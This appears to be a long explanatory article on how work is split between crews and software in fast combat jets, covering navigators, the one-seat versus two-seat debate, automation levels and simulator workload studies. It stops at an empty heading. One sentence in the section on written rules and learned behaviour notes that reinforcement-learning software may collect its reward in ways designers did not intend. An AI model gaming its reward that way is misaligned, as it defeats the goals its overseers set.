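# AI decision support and human crews in fast combat aircraft, from navigators to sixth-generation designs

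## Who does what in a combat jet

Fast combat aircraft are jet fighters and strike aircraft built to fight and survive at high speed with a crew of one or two. In a two-seater, the pilot usually sits in front and a weapon systems officer sits behind, running the sensors, weapons and often navigation. Older and naval titles for the same job include navigator, radar intercept officer and naval flight officer. Over several decades, software has taken over much of the second crew member's work, and many newer fighters have only one seat. Developers are now testing artificial intelligence (AI) to advise the pilot, to fly the aircraft itself, and to fly drones alongside crewed aircraft. Air combat often leaves only seconds for a decision, so the division of work between crew and software matters.

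### The work in one night's flying

On the night of 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Major Benjamin Coffey was flying an American F-15E Strike Eagle, a two-seat jet, with Captain Lacie Hester as his weapon systems officer. According to crew interviews in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Silver Star Airpower* (2025), their radar showed one contact, then another, then 20 to 30. The contacts might have been cars, so Hester pointed the jet's targeting pod, a sensor meant for ground targets, at the area. She saw open desert with no roads, which meant the contacts heading west were real targets rather than cars.

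Coffey and Hester were also mission commanders that night, responsible for several "lanes" of airspace. They faced more targets than they could shoot down, so they prioritised the one-way attack drones and told other crews where to go. Most of the fighters fired all eight of their air-to-air missiles in about 20 minutes. One of Coffey and Hester's missiles failed to leave the aircraft, which forced them to land. They went to a bunker when the base alarm sounded, then took off in a second jet during a small gap in the air-defence fire.

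On the second flight the crew ran out of usable missiles and tried the gun. TWZ's *F-15E Pilot Recounts Having To Switch To Guns After Missiles Ran Dry* reports that they descended and slowed towards a drone they could barely see, fired and missed. Coffey felt the ground getting closer and judged another attempt too dangerous, so the crew went back to directing other fighters and handing off targets. Later another F-15E crew fired at a drone approaching a city, then decided against a second interception because of the people below and passed the target to coalition fighters further back.

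Eight kinds of work run through these events. The right-hand column below gives the usual pattern in an F-15E, which crews can vary.

| Work | What it involved that night | Who does it in an F-15E |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Keeping clear of the ground and other jets in the dark | Pilot |
| Navigating | Patrolling a lane, avoiding defended zones, returning to base | Both have a moving map; the weapon systems officer often navigates |
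| Sensing | Searching with radar, pointing the targeting pod | Shared |
| Identifying | Telling drones from cars | Shared; Hester used the pod |
| Communicating | Directing fighters, telling partners where the threat was | Shared |
| Choosing tactics | Taking drones first, giving up the gun attack | Shared |
| Releasing weapons | Firing missiles, then the gun | Pilot against aircraft; weapon systems officer guides bombs |
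| Defending the aircraft | Watching for debris and friendly air defences | Shared, with warning sensors and decoys |

The tasks overlapped. In *Gallantry under fire* (Brown), the air force's own account of the night, Coffey describes pilots working the radar while trying not to hit the ground or their formation leaders, as new data kept coming in. These recollections, which decorated crews gave to a sympathetic magazine and the service's press office, are good evidence of what the work involved. But nobody timed who did what or flew the same mission with one person aboard, so the recollections cannot show how much the second crew member contributed.

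*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. *Situation awareness* is knowing what is around the aircraft, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hester's check with the pod improved situation awareness but added some workload, and many cockpit decisions involve the same trade-off.

Distance also changes the crew's work. *Within visual range*, they can see the opponent, and much of their effort goes into manoeuvre. *Beyond visual range*, they can detect the opponent only with sensors. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article by a Spanish fighter pilot at a NATO-affiliated centre, lists the demands of combat beyond visual range: rapid computation of distances, relative positions, heights, speeds and weapons, against an enemy who uses deception and electronic warfare. Most of the April fight took place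 on radar. The gun attack brought Coffey and Hester within visual range, at night and close to the ground.

### Two seats, one seat and uncrewed wingmen

When a two-seat jet attacks a ground target, the crew's roles are fairly distinct. The pilot can detect and engage enemy aircraft while the weapon systems officer finds the target and guides the weapon to it, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *F-15E Strike Eagle* (2025). The F-15E's rear cockpit has four screens, which can show radar, infrared or electronic-warfare information, and two hand controls for changing displays and refining targets. The front has three similar screens, a head-up display and a helmet display that lets the pilot read flight and weapon data without looking down.

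The pilot and weapon systems officer also divide the talking. One weapon systems officer told Taunton, in *A backseat view of combat airstrikes*, that the pilot can arrange airspace and refuelling while the back-seater talks to the controller on the ground, finds the target and readies a weapon. Another said a crew speaks to half a dozen agencies before reaching the strike area. In the U.S. Air Force's *Strike Eagle pilots destroy targets*, a back-seater describes concentrating entirely on the bomb during the run-in while his pilot looks for threats outside. A second airman in that article says that sensors can fail or miss something, and that having two people looking provides a backup when they do.

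The fact sheet goes further and states that a crew of two can manage more demanding simultaneous tasks than a pilot alone. That is plausible, but the claim comes from the service that bought the aircraft, and it does not show how well a pilot alone would do with better software.

In a single-seat jet, the pilot, the software and the other aircraft in the formation share all eight kinds of work. Some of the software is old. Even the two-seat F-15E computes its own position from a laser gyroscope and satellite signals, can follow the terrain at low altitude with the pilot's hands off the controls, and passes target data to its guided bombs automatically. None of these functions requires a second person to operate it continuously.

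But more software does not always reduce the pilot's work. In *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force laboratory paper from the late 1980s, McDaniel compared the crowded cockpit of the F-4 Phantom with the cleaner ones then being designed. In the F-4, each switch did one thing. In the newer cockpits, a pilot might step through several menus to reach the same function, in a faster aircraft with less time to spare. The pilot also had to enter data, enable automatic functions and check that they were working. McDaniel wrote before today's interfaces existed, so his comparison is weak evidence about any particular modern jet, but these four kinds of work are still useful to look for.

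An AI agent, meaning software that chooses actions from what it senses, can go further and fly the aircraft. Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has pursued this idea. The pilot trusts the agent to control the aircraft but still decides how to engage, which targets come first and which weapon to use. Uncrewed wingmen, which are drones that fly and fight with crewed aircraft, spread the flying and sensing over several aircraft, and somebody has to direct them. The 2022 Joint Air Power Competence Centre article forecasts that this will raise the pilot's workload dramatically and concludes that AI will have to manage part of the load.

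### Decision support and delegation

*Decision support* is software that informs, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision. *Delegation* gives a machine authority to carry out a task, within stated limits, without a person approving each step. A display that marks the most dangerous drone is decision support. An autopilot that holds the jet 200 feet above the ground has delegated authority, even if the pilot switched it on.

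McDaniel treated all fighter automation as authority on loan from the pilot. The loan lasts only as long as the machine performs acceptably, and the pilot can withdraw it at will. He set out levels of automation from zero to ten, and five of them mark the border well:

- Operator aiding (level 2): the software supplies information or suggestions and takes no other action.
- Consent (level 6): it displays the action it is about to take and waits, indefinitely, for a "go".
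- Optional consent (level 7): it announces the action, waits for a fixed time and then acts unless the operator stops it.
- Monitored automation (level 9): it acts while the operator watches, and the operator can stop it but not change what it does.
- Total automation (level 10): it needs neither monitoring nor a response, although the operator may still disable it.

If the pilot is busy and does not respond, nothing happens at level 6, but the action goes ahead at level 7. This difference is commonly described as having a *human in the loop*, who must approve an action before it happens, or a *human on the loop*, who watches and can stop it. For weapons, McDaniel allowed only a human in the loop, requiring the pilot to give at least informed consent before an otherwise automatic process can fire.

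A human on the loop is an effective safeguard only while paying attention. McDaniel cited an L-1011 airliner that descended into a Florida swamp on autopilot while its crew dealt with a faulty warning light. There were three people in the cockpit, as in the other accidents he listed, and any of them could have kept watch. Airliners are not fighters, but the case suggests that an extra crew member won't necessarily act as an extra monitor.

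### Four stages, applied to a missile warning

A machine may do one part of a task completely and another part not at all, so a single scale from manual to automatic can't fully describe its role. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Automation can do each stage to a low or a high degree, so a designer can ask how much to automate at each one instead of how "autonomous" the whole aircraft should be. They took care over this because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

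A missile warning makes the scheme concrete. Many military aircraft carry the ALE-47, a dispenser that ejects decoys such as chaff, which confuses radar, and flares, which draw off heat-seeking missiles. It can take data from radar, missile and laser warning sensors. Symetrics Industries' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a manufacturer's brochure, sets out three main modes, which fit the four stages like this:

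| Stage | Manual | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Crew, by eye or from warning displays | System | System |
| Analyse it | Crew decides whether decoys are necessary | System | System |
| Select a decision | Crew picks a preprogrammed response | System picks decoys, pattern and timing | System picks decoys, pattern and timing |
| Carry out the action | System, after the crew consents | System, after the crew consents | System, without waiting for consent |

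In semi-automatic mode the machine does nearly all the analysis, but a human is still in the loop because a crew member must press a button before it responds. That press may be a real judgement, or it may be a reflex by someone who has had no time to look at the threat. In fully automatic mode the crew is on the loop at best, since the decoys may be released before anyone can object. The human decisions were made earlier, when engineers programmed the responses and the crew chose the mode.

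BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, another manufacturer's account, recommends the automatic response as the most protective. BAE is promoting its own product, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since a flare released too late is useless and an unnecessary one usually does little harm. The same reasoning does not apply to firing a missile, because the target may turn out to be a friendly aircraft.

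### Written rules and learned behaviour

The software at any of these stages may follow rules that people wrote or behaviour that it learned. In an expert-rule system, engineers and pilots write the conditions and responses by hand, such as releasing chaff and turning if a radar-guided missile approaches from behind. A reader can trace each response to its rule, but situations that nobody foresaw may have no suitable rule. *Reinforcement learning* trains software by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In the standard form, the goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting behind the opponent, which is called reward shaping. The software can practise in simulators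 far faster than a pilot can fly, and it may find manoeuvres that no one wrote down. It may also learn to collect the reward in a way its designers did not want, and the Joint Air Power Competence Centre article warns that incomplete information in training can lead to ineffective or dangerous decisions.

### Four arrangements in dispute

The argument over future cockpits comes down to four arrangements:

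1. **Two people.** A pilot and a weapon systems officer share the work, with software helping both.
2. **One pilot with an AI adviser.** The pilot flies and decides. The software assesses threats, gives warnings and suggests manoeuvres or tactics.
3. **A pilot who commands while AI flies.** The person aboard chooses targets and weapons, and an AI agent handles the aircraft.
4. **No person aboard.** An AI agent flies, and any human who commands it is on the ground or in another aircraft.

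Real aircraft can combine these arrangements. A two-seat jet might lead uncrewed wingmen, and a jet could move from the second arrangement to the third mid-flight if its adviser had authority to take the controls in an emergency. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article describes a harder case, in which a pilot loses consciousness in a violent turn and someone must have decided beforehand whether the AI may use weapons.

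People often call all of these "human-AI teams", and the shared label causes trouble when findings about one are applied to another. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 53 experimental papers into five types of team, from an AI assistant to groups whose members work together more equally. One study had a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building, and another had two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs from the air. Hughes and Habli doubt that insights transfer freely between such different teams. Their search covered only work that used the phrase "human-AI team", which leaves out much of the older cockpit research, but the same caution applies there because a result about an AI that advises the crew may not hold for one that flies the aircraft.

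The historical record and current designs can show what air forces chose and the reasons they gave. Surveys show what aircrew believe, accident reports show how a particular division of work failed, and rules show what an institution permits. Simulator tests, measurements of human speed, studies of trust, prototype assistants and flight trials can show how people and software performed on the tasks the testers set, but those tasks may have been much simpler than the ones crews faced on the night of 13 April 2024.

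## Navigators and weapon systems officers, and why some lost their seats

The second seat in fast jets goes back to the night fighters of the Second World War, whose pilots could not find their targets by eye. In *Conquering the Night*, an official history of the American night squadrons, McFarland (1998) writes that a pilot could usually see a blacked-out aircraft only within about 750 feet. Ground radar could guide a fighter to within five or ten miles of a bomber formation, which was close enough for the pilot to find it by day but not at night. Over Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, 165 British fighter sorties brought down none of the 437 German bombers. Engineers then made radar sets small enough to fit inside the fighter, and a second crew member was needed to read them.

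### The radar operator in a night fighter

The American P-61 Black Widow had places for a pilot, a radar operator and a gunner. The radar operator faced backwards, with the radar screen between his knees. In a typical interception, a ground controller watched both aircraft on radar and directed the fighter by radio to a point several miles behind the intruder. The radar operator then found the target on the fighter's own set and talked the pilot towards it. The pilot took over once he could see the target, because he had to recognise it before firing and aim the guns by eye. He usually had a radar screen too, but avoided looking at it for fear of ruining his night vision.

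The second person was therefore needed partly because of how human eyes work, and a more skilled pilot would have had the same trouble. The two also had to practise together, because the operator lost track of the picture if the pilot turned roughly. McFarland describes Johnson and Montgomery, who flew together from August 1942 to the end of the war. On one mission, Johnson's oxygen mask slipped and blurred his sight. Montgomery kept their fighter behind a target for fifteen minutes, but Johnson never saw it.

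The gunner was easier to do without. Some P-61s flew without the remote-controlled turret, and in others the pilot could fire it himself, so the gunner sometimes stayed on the ground.

The US Army Air Forces also tried doing without the radar operator. In 1944 they sent two P-51s and two P-38s, all single-seat fighters, on 21 sorties over France with a British night squadron. The fighters had no success, and one P-38 was lost. The trial was very small, but it persuaded the Americans that a night fighter needed two engines and more than one crew member. At Leyte in the Philippines, however, speed mattered more than a second crew member against high-flying Japanese intruders. The P-61 was too slow to catch them, and its pilots had to ask for help from Marine Hellcats, which had one engine and one seat.

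### Four jets with a second crew member

*WWII Night Fighters*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, traces a line from wartime night fighters to the all-weather interceptors of the 1950s and later. Some of these jets, such as the F-89 and F-94, kept a radar operator, while others, such as the F-102 and F-106, had only a pilot. Their job was fairly predictable. According to *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), weapon designers of that era expected ground controllers to steer fighters towards high-flying Soviet bombers, and expected the positions of friendly aircraft to be well known.

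The back-seater in the F-4 Phantom had a much wider range of work. According to StrategyPage's *Single Seat Syndrome* (2001), an opinion piece that favours two-seat fighters, this crew member operated the radar, fire-control and electronic-warfare equipment and was a useful extra pair of eyes. Older bombs needed nothing from the aircraft after release, but Sparrow missiles and laser-guided bombs needed guidance on their way to the target, so somebody had to attend to them while the pilot flew.

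In Vietnam, crews also had trouble telling enemy aircraft from friendly ones, and the devices that helped them do so gave them more equipment to operate. On a given day a few North Vietnamese fighters might be flying among hundreds of American aircraft, and a friendly jet with a broken transponder looked the same on radar as an enemy. By 1971 the US Air Force had fitted some F-4s with Combat Tree, which picked up replies from the transponders in Soviet-built fighters. According to Stillion, it could identify enemy aircraft up to 60 nautical miles away, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect them. Later F-4Es also carried a television camera with a telescope, which showed its picture on the back-seater's radar screen and let the crew identify a fighter at 10 miles or more.

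The A-6 Intruder, a Navy bomber, carried a bombardier/navigator beside the pilot. On a low-level attack at night, the pilot had to concentrate on avoiding the ground while the bombardier/navigator found the target and supplied the data needed to hit it. Britt and Cain (1993), in *A Study of USN Aircrew Attitudes Regarding Technology's Ability to Replace the Naval Flight Officer*, call this information often crucial to the mission. Cain had done the job. The study adds that some back-seaters only provide information while others also make decisions, so equipment able to replace one might not replace another.

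Crews had to interpret the radar screen to find a target. Colonel Gary Matthes of the US Air Force told a 1987 symposium that a target which shows up clearly from one direction may be invisible from another. Crews therefore had to predict what the screen would show before they could recognise the target. Matthes's talk appears in *The Man-Machine Interface in Tactical Aircraft Design and Combat Automation* (1988), the proceedings published by AGARD, a NATO research body.

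In the F-14 Tomcat, the radar intercept officer worked at much longer distances. The Tomcat defended aircraft carriers with a powerful radar and the Phoenix missile, which had hit targets more than 100 nautical miles away in tests. In the same proceedings, Air Vice-Marshal John Walker of the Royal Air Force estimated that a missile of this kind could threaten aircraft over nearly 39,000 square kilometres, an area that might contain well over 100 aircraft early in a European war. The radar intercept officer interpreted the radar picture and told the pilot where to go. The pilot depended on this officer partly because the designers had left some of that picture off the pilot's displays.

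The two-seat F-15E arrived after the US Air Force had gone back to favouring single-seat fighters. StrategyPage argues that all-weather bombing still required a second crew member to operate the equipment that finds the target and keeps the jet from hitting a mountain.

### Which inventions took over which tasks

Equipment took over the second crew member's work in pieces, and each piece left something for a person to decide.

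| Work | What the second person had done | What took it over | What people still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating | Kept track of position with radar, maps and instruments | Inertial and satellite navigation, moving maps | Choose the route and change it when the threat changed |
| Calculating | Worked out or entered data for flight and weapons | Digital mission computers | Choose the target and the weapon |
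| Running the radar | Adjusted the set and followed contacts | Automatic radar modes | Judge which contacts mattered |
| Operating switches | Worked the sensors while the pilot flew | Controls on the stick and throttle | Decide when to use each function |

An inertial navigation system tracks an aircraft's position by measuring its accelerations and turns and adding them up from a known starting point. Small errors build up over time, but satellite positions can correct them. Britt and Cain quote Vice Admiral Robert Dunn, a former commander of the Navy's Atlantic air forces, who thought these systems, together with radar, infrared sensors and moving maps, made navigation "a piece of cake". The US Air Force designed its C-17 transport to fly without a navigator.

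In fighters, some of the navigator's work moved to the planning room. Matthes wrote that a low-level mission might require 20 to 30 steerpoints, positions along the route that someone has to choose and enter into the inertial system. He favoured moving work from the cockpit to the ground but warned against letting preparation grow without limit. A plan made on the ground may also stop being useful when an unexpected missile site appears.

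Digital computers made aircraft easier to modify and operate. Engineers could add a weapon to the F/A-18 Hornet by reprogramming its mission computers, whereas an older jet would have needed extensive rewiring. The Hornet also had fly-by-wire controls, in which a computer moves the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick. Dunn argued that these controls removed most of the physical effort of flying.

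Radars also became simpler to operate. The first airborne sets filled the screen with reflections from the ground, and the operator had to pick out the target among them. By the 1980s, track-while-scan radars could follow 20 or so known contacts while searching for others. Walker pointed out that this was still only a fraction of the aircraft that might be within missile range.

The hands-on-throttle-and-stick layout put radar and weapon switches under the pilot's fingers. This saved time and let the pilot use the switches in hard turns. Walker told the symposium that an unsupported arm is effectively unusable at nine times the force of gravity, so a pilot could not reach across the cockpit for a switch.

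The new equipment also created work for the crew, as McDaniel's comparison of cockpits suggested. Britt and Cain describe a 1984 study in which Jones and Pisano found that an advanced navigation system would be highly effective but would take a disproportionate amount of the crew's time to monitor.

### The argument over the single-seat F/A-18

When the US Navy chose the single-seat Hornet, it had been buying mostly multi-seat attack aircraft for more than a decade. The Hornet was to replace both the two-seat F-4 and the single-seat A-7 attack aircraft, and its pilot would have to fight other aircraft as well as bomb. In 1986 Lieutenant Trotter defended the choice in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. He knew both single-seat and two-seat cockpits, but only as a pilot. He had flown more than 1,000 hours in each of the two-seat F-14 and the Hornet, and had taken part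 in the Hornet's first extended deployment at sea.

His main point was that a Hornet pilot could see the whole radar picture at once and act on it, while the crew of a two-seat fighter had to talk first. The radar intercept officer had to describe the picture, the pilot had to understand the description, and the two had to agree on what to do. This took time while the opposing aircraft might be closing at over 1,000 knots, and a misheard message late in the attack could be disastrous. When two such fighters flew together, four people had to coordinate instead of two.

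The argument applies best when the pilot can read the picture without help. If the radar image is hard to interpret, a single-seat pilot avoids a conversation with a back-seater but has to interpret the image alone. Trotter correctly counts two people in a pair of single-seat aircraft against four in a pair of two-seaters. Removing the back-seaters ends the conversations inside each aircraft, but the two pilots must still talk to each other over the radio, where other crews are talking too.

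Opponents of the single seat worried about saturation, when a pilot has more to do than one person can manage. Trotter largely accepted this concern. He wrote that the Hornet's sensors could supply more information than the cockpit could display or the pilot could look at, so the cockpit had to prioritize what was essential to survival. He also expected almost certain disaster for a Hornet attacking alone against surface-to-air missiles, enemy fighters with long-range missiles, and jamming. He acknowledged that most tacticians would agree that a two-person crew survives longer in those conditions when one aircraft is compared with another.

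He replied that the Navy's fighter and light-attack squadrons flew in sections of two or divisions of four, not alone, and that the pilots could warn and support one another. He thought studies of lone aircraft therefore understated how well single-seat jets would survive.

The reply is a reasonable account of how the Navy meant to fight, but it compares two Hornets with one F-14. Two Hornets carry as many people as one F-14 and bring a second set of weapons and sensors. But F-14s also fly in formation, and two of them have four people to share the work. A formation also gives less help to a pilot who has lost his wingman or must deal with an urgent problem in his own cockpit.

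Both sides agreed that two people keep a better lookout than one, but they disagreed about how much a formation makes up for the missing pair of eyes. According to Stillion, sharp vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide. A pilot searching an area 90 degrees across and 20 degrees high has about a 1 in 450 chance, at each glance, of noticing a fighter seven nautical miles away. The chance rises to about 1 in 110 at three miles and 1 in 5 at two. Aircraft in formation can watch each other's blind spots behind and below, but even a disciplined formation is unlikely to see an attacker more than about two and a half miles away.

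Stillion's calculation also assumes that a pilot spends only about a fifth of his time looking out, because he has so much else to do. A second crew member can add to that lookout, though not while looking down at a radar screen. Trotter added that long-range missiles without a smoke trail might be impossible to see from any cockpit, and that warning sensors and jammers mattered more against them.

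### Training costs and airframe size

Adding a back-seater means paying to train and employ another officer. Trotter put the usual cost of training a Navy pilot at $1 million and thought that a naval flight officer cost about the same, not counting salary and retirement pay over a career. Two-seat aircraft were also usually larger, which made them easier to see and to detect on radar, and they took up more of a carrier's deck and hangar. A loss could kill two people instead of one, although advocates of the second seat argued that having another crew member made a loss less likely.

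Speaking in 1987, Walker calculated the cost of navigators for a hypothetical British force of 100 two-seat jets. With one and a half crews per aircraft, the force would need 150 navigators at any time, or 3,000 navigator-years over 20 years. An average navigator's career lasted 18.3 years, but only about a third of that was on the front line, so each navigator supplied a little over six front-line years. The force would therefore have to train 491 navigators, at roughly £1.6 million each. After spreading out the training costs and including pay and pensions, Walker estimated that the same money could buy 27.5% more aircraft at £20 million each.

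This is a substantial sum, but the calculation leaves out the pilots, fuel and maintenance that the additional jets would need. It also leaves out how many aircraft a second crew member might save and how many more targets a crew of two might hit. Walker suggested that engineers could use a budget of that size to solve the problem of handling information in a single-seat cockpit, rather than leaving the pilot alone with the existing equipment.

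### Why combat records do not settle it

The *Proceedings* article described an exercise that seemed to favour the Hornet. Commander Raymond Thomas and his wingman, in two single-seat Hornets, were escorting nine attack aircraft when two Marine F-4s and an A-4, with five crew between them, came to intercept. The Hornet pilots found their opponents on radar at 60 miles, came round behind them and claimed all three. But Thomas attributed most of the result to the Hornet's radar, which was far newer than the Phantom's. He also commanded the Hornet squadron, and a single exercise described by one side is weak evidence.

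Vietnam offers many more fights but presents a similar difficulty. All American F-4s had two crew members, so the changes in their results during the war had other causes. In the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, according to Stillion, Sparrow missiles hit only 8% of the time and Sidewinders 15%, against 71% and 65% in tests before the war. In 1972 the US Air Force introduced Teaball, a system that analysts on the ground used to track enemy fighters and tell pilots where they were. Balloons to Drones' *Making a MiG-Killer* ranks it alongside the Navy's Top Gun training as a cause of American success that year. Comparing the F-4's earlier and later results therefore measures the effects of missiles, ground control and training, not the effect of a second crew member.

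Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* lists some of the problems identified by the US Air Force's study of the war's air combat. Crews who flew many kinds of mission seldom had the chance to master air combat, and few had practised against small, agile fighters before meeting them. Those shot down rarely saw the attacker, but this is weak evidence for adding a second crew member as a lookout, because F-4 crews already included one. The Mitchell Institute's *A Comparative Analysis of USAF Fixed Wing Aircraft Losses in Southeast Asia* compares losses of the two-seat F-4 with those of the F-105 and F-100. This comparison is also weak evidence on the value of a second crew member, because the aircraft differed in much more than crew size.

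Victory counts are unreliable. Stillion compared American and Russian claims from part of the Korean War with the losses each side later acknowledged. The Americans had claimed 2.37 times as many victories as they had won, and the Russians 2.64 times. Lists of aces can also mislead. According to StrategyPage, two of the top three American aces in Vietnam were back-seaters, but both people in an F-4 received credit for a victory, and a capable back-seater could collect victories with several pilots.

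The large trials at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada between 1974 and 1978 came closer to controlled conditions. In AIMVAL and ACEVAL, crews in single-seat F-15s and two-seat F-14s fought F-5Es, small fighters that stood in for Soviet ones. The organisers wanted to compare missiles and tactics, so they did not vary the number of seats within one type of aircraft. The F-14 and F-15 also differed in radar and handling. Skytrailer's *AIMVAL/ACEVAL* reports that situation awareness had more effect on who won than anything else, even where people had expected better hardware to decide the outcome. It therefore matters whether a second person improves situation awareness, but the trials were not set up to measure this.

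Accidents provide another, larger comparison. In *A Study of the Contribution of Human Factors to Human-Machine System Failures*, Davis examined 497 reports of flight mishaps in US Navy and Marine Corps tactical jets from 1997 to 2007. Skill-based errors and problems with attention and thinking were significantly more common with one operator, so a second person may catch some of these mistakes. But multi-crew jets had nearly the same rate of the most severe accidents as single-seat jets, and significantly more of the least severe ones. The groups flew different aircraft, and avoiding accidents in mostly routine flying is a different task from surviving combat.

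Trotter's own accident figures show how much the aircraft itself can affect safety. The Hornet had 5.21 severe accidents per 100,000 flight hours in its early years, while the F-14's rate had approached 20 during its introduction. The Hornet also had newer engines and computers, so the difference is hard to attribute to the lack of a second crew member.

### Where the second seat remained

Money and institutional preference influenced these decisions along with performance. Britt and Cain found surprisingly few studies that compared one seat with two, and cite the researcher Crawford, who blamed "economic and political factors" for the lack of data. StrategyPage accuses US Air Force fighter pilots of disliking back-seaters and wanting the cockpit to themselves. Even so, it says the service kept two people in the F-4G, which hunted air-defence radars, and in the F-15E. In both jets the crew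 had to interpret several sensors and respond to threats while continuing an attack.

The US Navy bought the Super Hornet in both a single-seat version, the F/A-18E, and a two-seat version, the F/A-18F. The aviation website BoltFlight's *How the US Navy Uses the F/A-18E vs. F/A-18F Super Hornet Variants* reports that a typical carrier air wing now has one squadron of two-seat Super Hornets, while the other fighter squadrons fly single-seat Super Hornets and F-35Cs. No version of the F-35 has a second seat. Electronic attack aircraft still carry more than one person, although the EA-18G has a crew of two and its predecessor had four.

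The first jobs to disappear were those an engineer could define exactly, such as computing a position or keeping a radar pointed at a contact. It was harder to specify when a crew should abandon its plan, or which of two urgent problems the pilot had failed to notice. A second person could take on such problems without anyone having listed them in advance. That advantage cannot be measured from the historical record, because air forces almost always changed the aircraft when they changed the crew size. Simulators let researchers keep the aircraft the same, as the Center for Naval Analyses did in 1985 with one-seat and two-seat versions of the F/A-18.

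## Simulator tests and aircrew surveys comparing one seat with two

In the 1985 comparison, US Navy crews flew five kinds of mission in a McDonnell air-combat simulator, against different levels of threat. Britt and Cain report that the two-seat crews did better overall. The result is suggestive, but a gap that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if the second seat made no difference, which falls short of the usual standard of 5 in 100. The two-seat crews had no significant advantage in night attack, and the single pilots did slightly better when attacking in bad weather, although people often cite these missions to defend the second seat. The overall score combined several measures of survival and success, which could hide such reversals.

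In 1987 General Dynamics compared one-seat and two-seat versions of its F-16 for reconnaissance. It recommended two seats for night flights against strong defences, but suggested a design change that might let one pilot do the job. It had designed the scenario so that crews could not avoid every threat. Britt and Cain suspect that the Navy's scenario made avoidance easier, which would explain why the two studies disagreed about night missions. If they are right, the measured value of a second person depends heavily on how hard the test's designers make the mission.

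Both studies were about how many people should fly a given jet. In the 1990s the US Air Force began to examine whether new equipment could make up for the lack of a second crew member.

### A simulated F-15E and an imagined cockpit

The Air Force's Wright Laboratory wanted to design a single-seat fighter that could strike fixed and mobile targets at night and in bad weather. It started from the two-seat F-15E because that jet already performed the mission well. *Integrated Mission Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)* (Montecalvo, Rolek and colleagues, 1994) describes the programme's first test, which used four active-duty fighter pilots, two of whom flew the F-15E and two the F-16.

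The pilots flew a scripted night strike that lasted about ten minutes. A command aircraft diverted them to a Scud missile launcher on a bridge. They entered the new route, evaded a surface-to-air missile, climbed to make a radar map of the target area, found the launcher and steered a laser-guided bomb onto it. On the way out they shot down an enemy aircraft.

The simulator responded to the stick and throttle, but its cockpit displays were static images. The pilots said aloud which controls they would use, and an experimenter brought up the next image. In the two-seat runs, the experimenter also did the weapon systems officer's tasks. No run had a real two-person crew, so the test left out the misunderstandings that slow crews down and the unprompted warnings that might save them.

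Each pilot flew 15 scored runs, three in each of five conditions. In one condition the pilot only flew. In the other four, the pilot either worked through the displays without flying or did both jobs, each with and without the weapon systems officer's help. To increase the load, the researchers had the pilots steer by hand instead of using the F-15E's automatic terrain following, which may have made flying alone seem harder than it would be in the real jet.

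The pilots rated the advanced single-seat cockpit from a written story, without flying it. They first heard a briefing on seven technologies that the researchers expected to be available by 2005. They then read about a pilot called Jack, who flew a similar mission with all seven, and as they read they rated the workload they would expect in his place. The story favoured the new cockpit, with Jack marvelling at the accuracy of his sensors and reflecting on how much easier cockpits have become. His jet also carries satellite-guided bombs, which need no action from the pilot after release, whereas the F-15E pilots had to keep a laser on the target. Some of the reduction in workload may therefore be due to the bombs rather than the cockpit.

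### How the pilots rated their workload

Montecalvo and colleagues used two rating methods, one of which was the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). In SWAT, a pilot scores time pressure, mental effort and psychological stress from 1 to 3 each. Before the test, each pilot sorted 27 cards, one for each possible combination of scores, from the lowest workload to the highest, and a statistical procedure converted the order into a personal scale from 0 to 100. Researchers generally take a score of 40 or more as a sign that workload could harm the mission.

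With the Subjective Workload Dominance technique (SWORD), pilots compare two situations at a time and mark which one is more demanding, and by how much. They did this at the end of the test, for three tasks in each of the three cockpits. The two methods agreed only in part:

| Cockpits compared | SWAT, whole mission | SWORD, finding the target and using weapons | SWORD, replanning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
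| One-seat and two-seat F-15E | No significant difference | One-seat significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Imagined cockpit and two-seat F-15E | Imagined cockpit significantly lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Imagined cockpit and one-seat F-15E | Imagined cockpit significantly lower | Imagined cockpit significantly lower | No significant difference |

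Overall, the one-seat F-15E had the highest workload, and the imagined cockpit had a slightly lower workload than the two-seat F-15E. Montecalvo and colleagues concluded that simply removing the back-seater from an F-15E was not a workable way to fly these missions. The SWORD ratings support this conclusion, though the SWAT ratings do not clearly do so. With only four pilots, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

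The replanning task, entering a new route, had an average SWAT score below 40, the lowest of the five events that the pilots rated. But the command aircraft had already supplied the route points, the target and the latest threats, so the pilots only had to type in the coordinates and study the result. They did not have to work out a new plan, the task where another person's judgement might have helped most.

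Evading the missile scored highest. Psychological stress was close to its maximum of 3 even in the imagined cockpit, while time pressure and mental effort were noticeably lower. Montecalvo and colleagues doubted that better displays alone would relieve this kind of stress. Some pilots complained that they could not be killed in the simulator and wanted its missiles to be dangerous and its crashes fatal. Without these, the test could not show whether a crew of two would have survived more often.

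In an earlier Air Force project, pilots rated the workload of proposed equipment from descriptions, and researchers later simulated some of it. The correlation between the imagined ratings and those given in the simulator was 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. Pilots can therefore predict fairly well which parts of a mission will be harder. But every imagined rating could be 20 points too low without changing the correlation. Montecalvo and colleagues suggested that imagined ratings might be too low because pilots tend to judge an idea by its benefits, and workload sometimes rises once engineers turn the idea into controls and displays that somebody has to operate.

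### The technologies that pilots wanted

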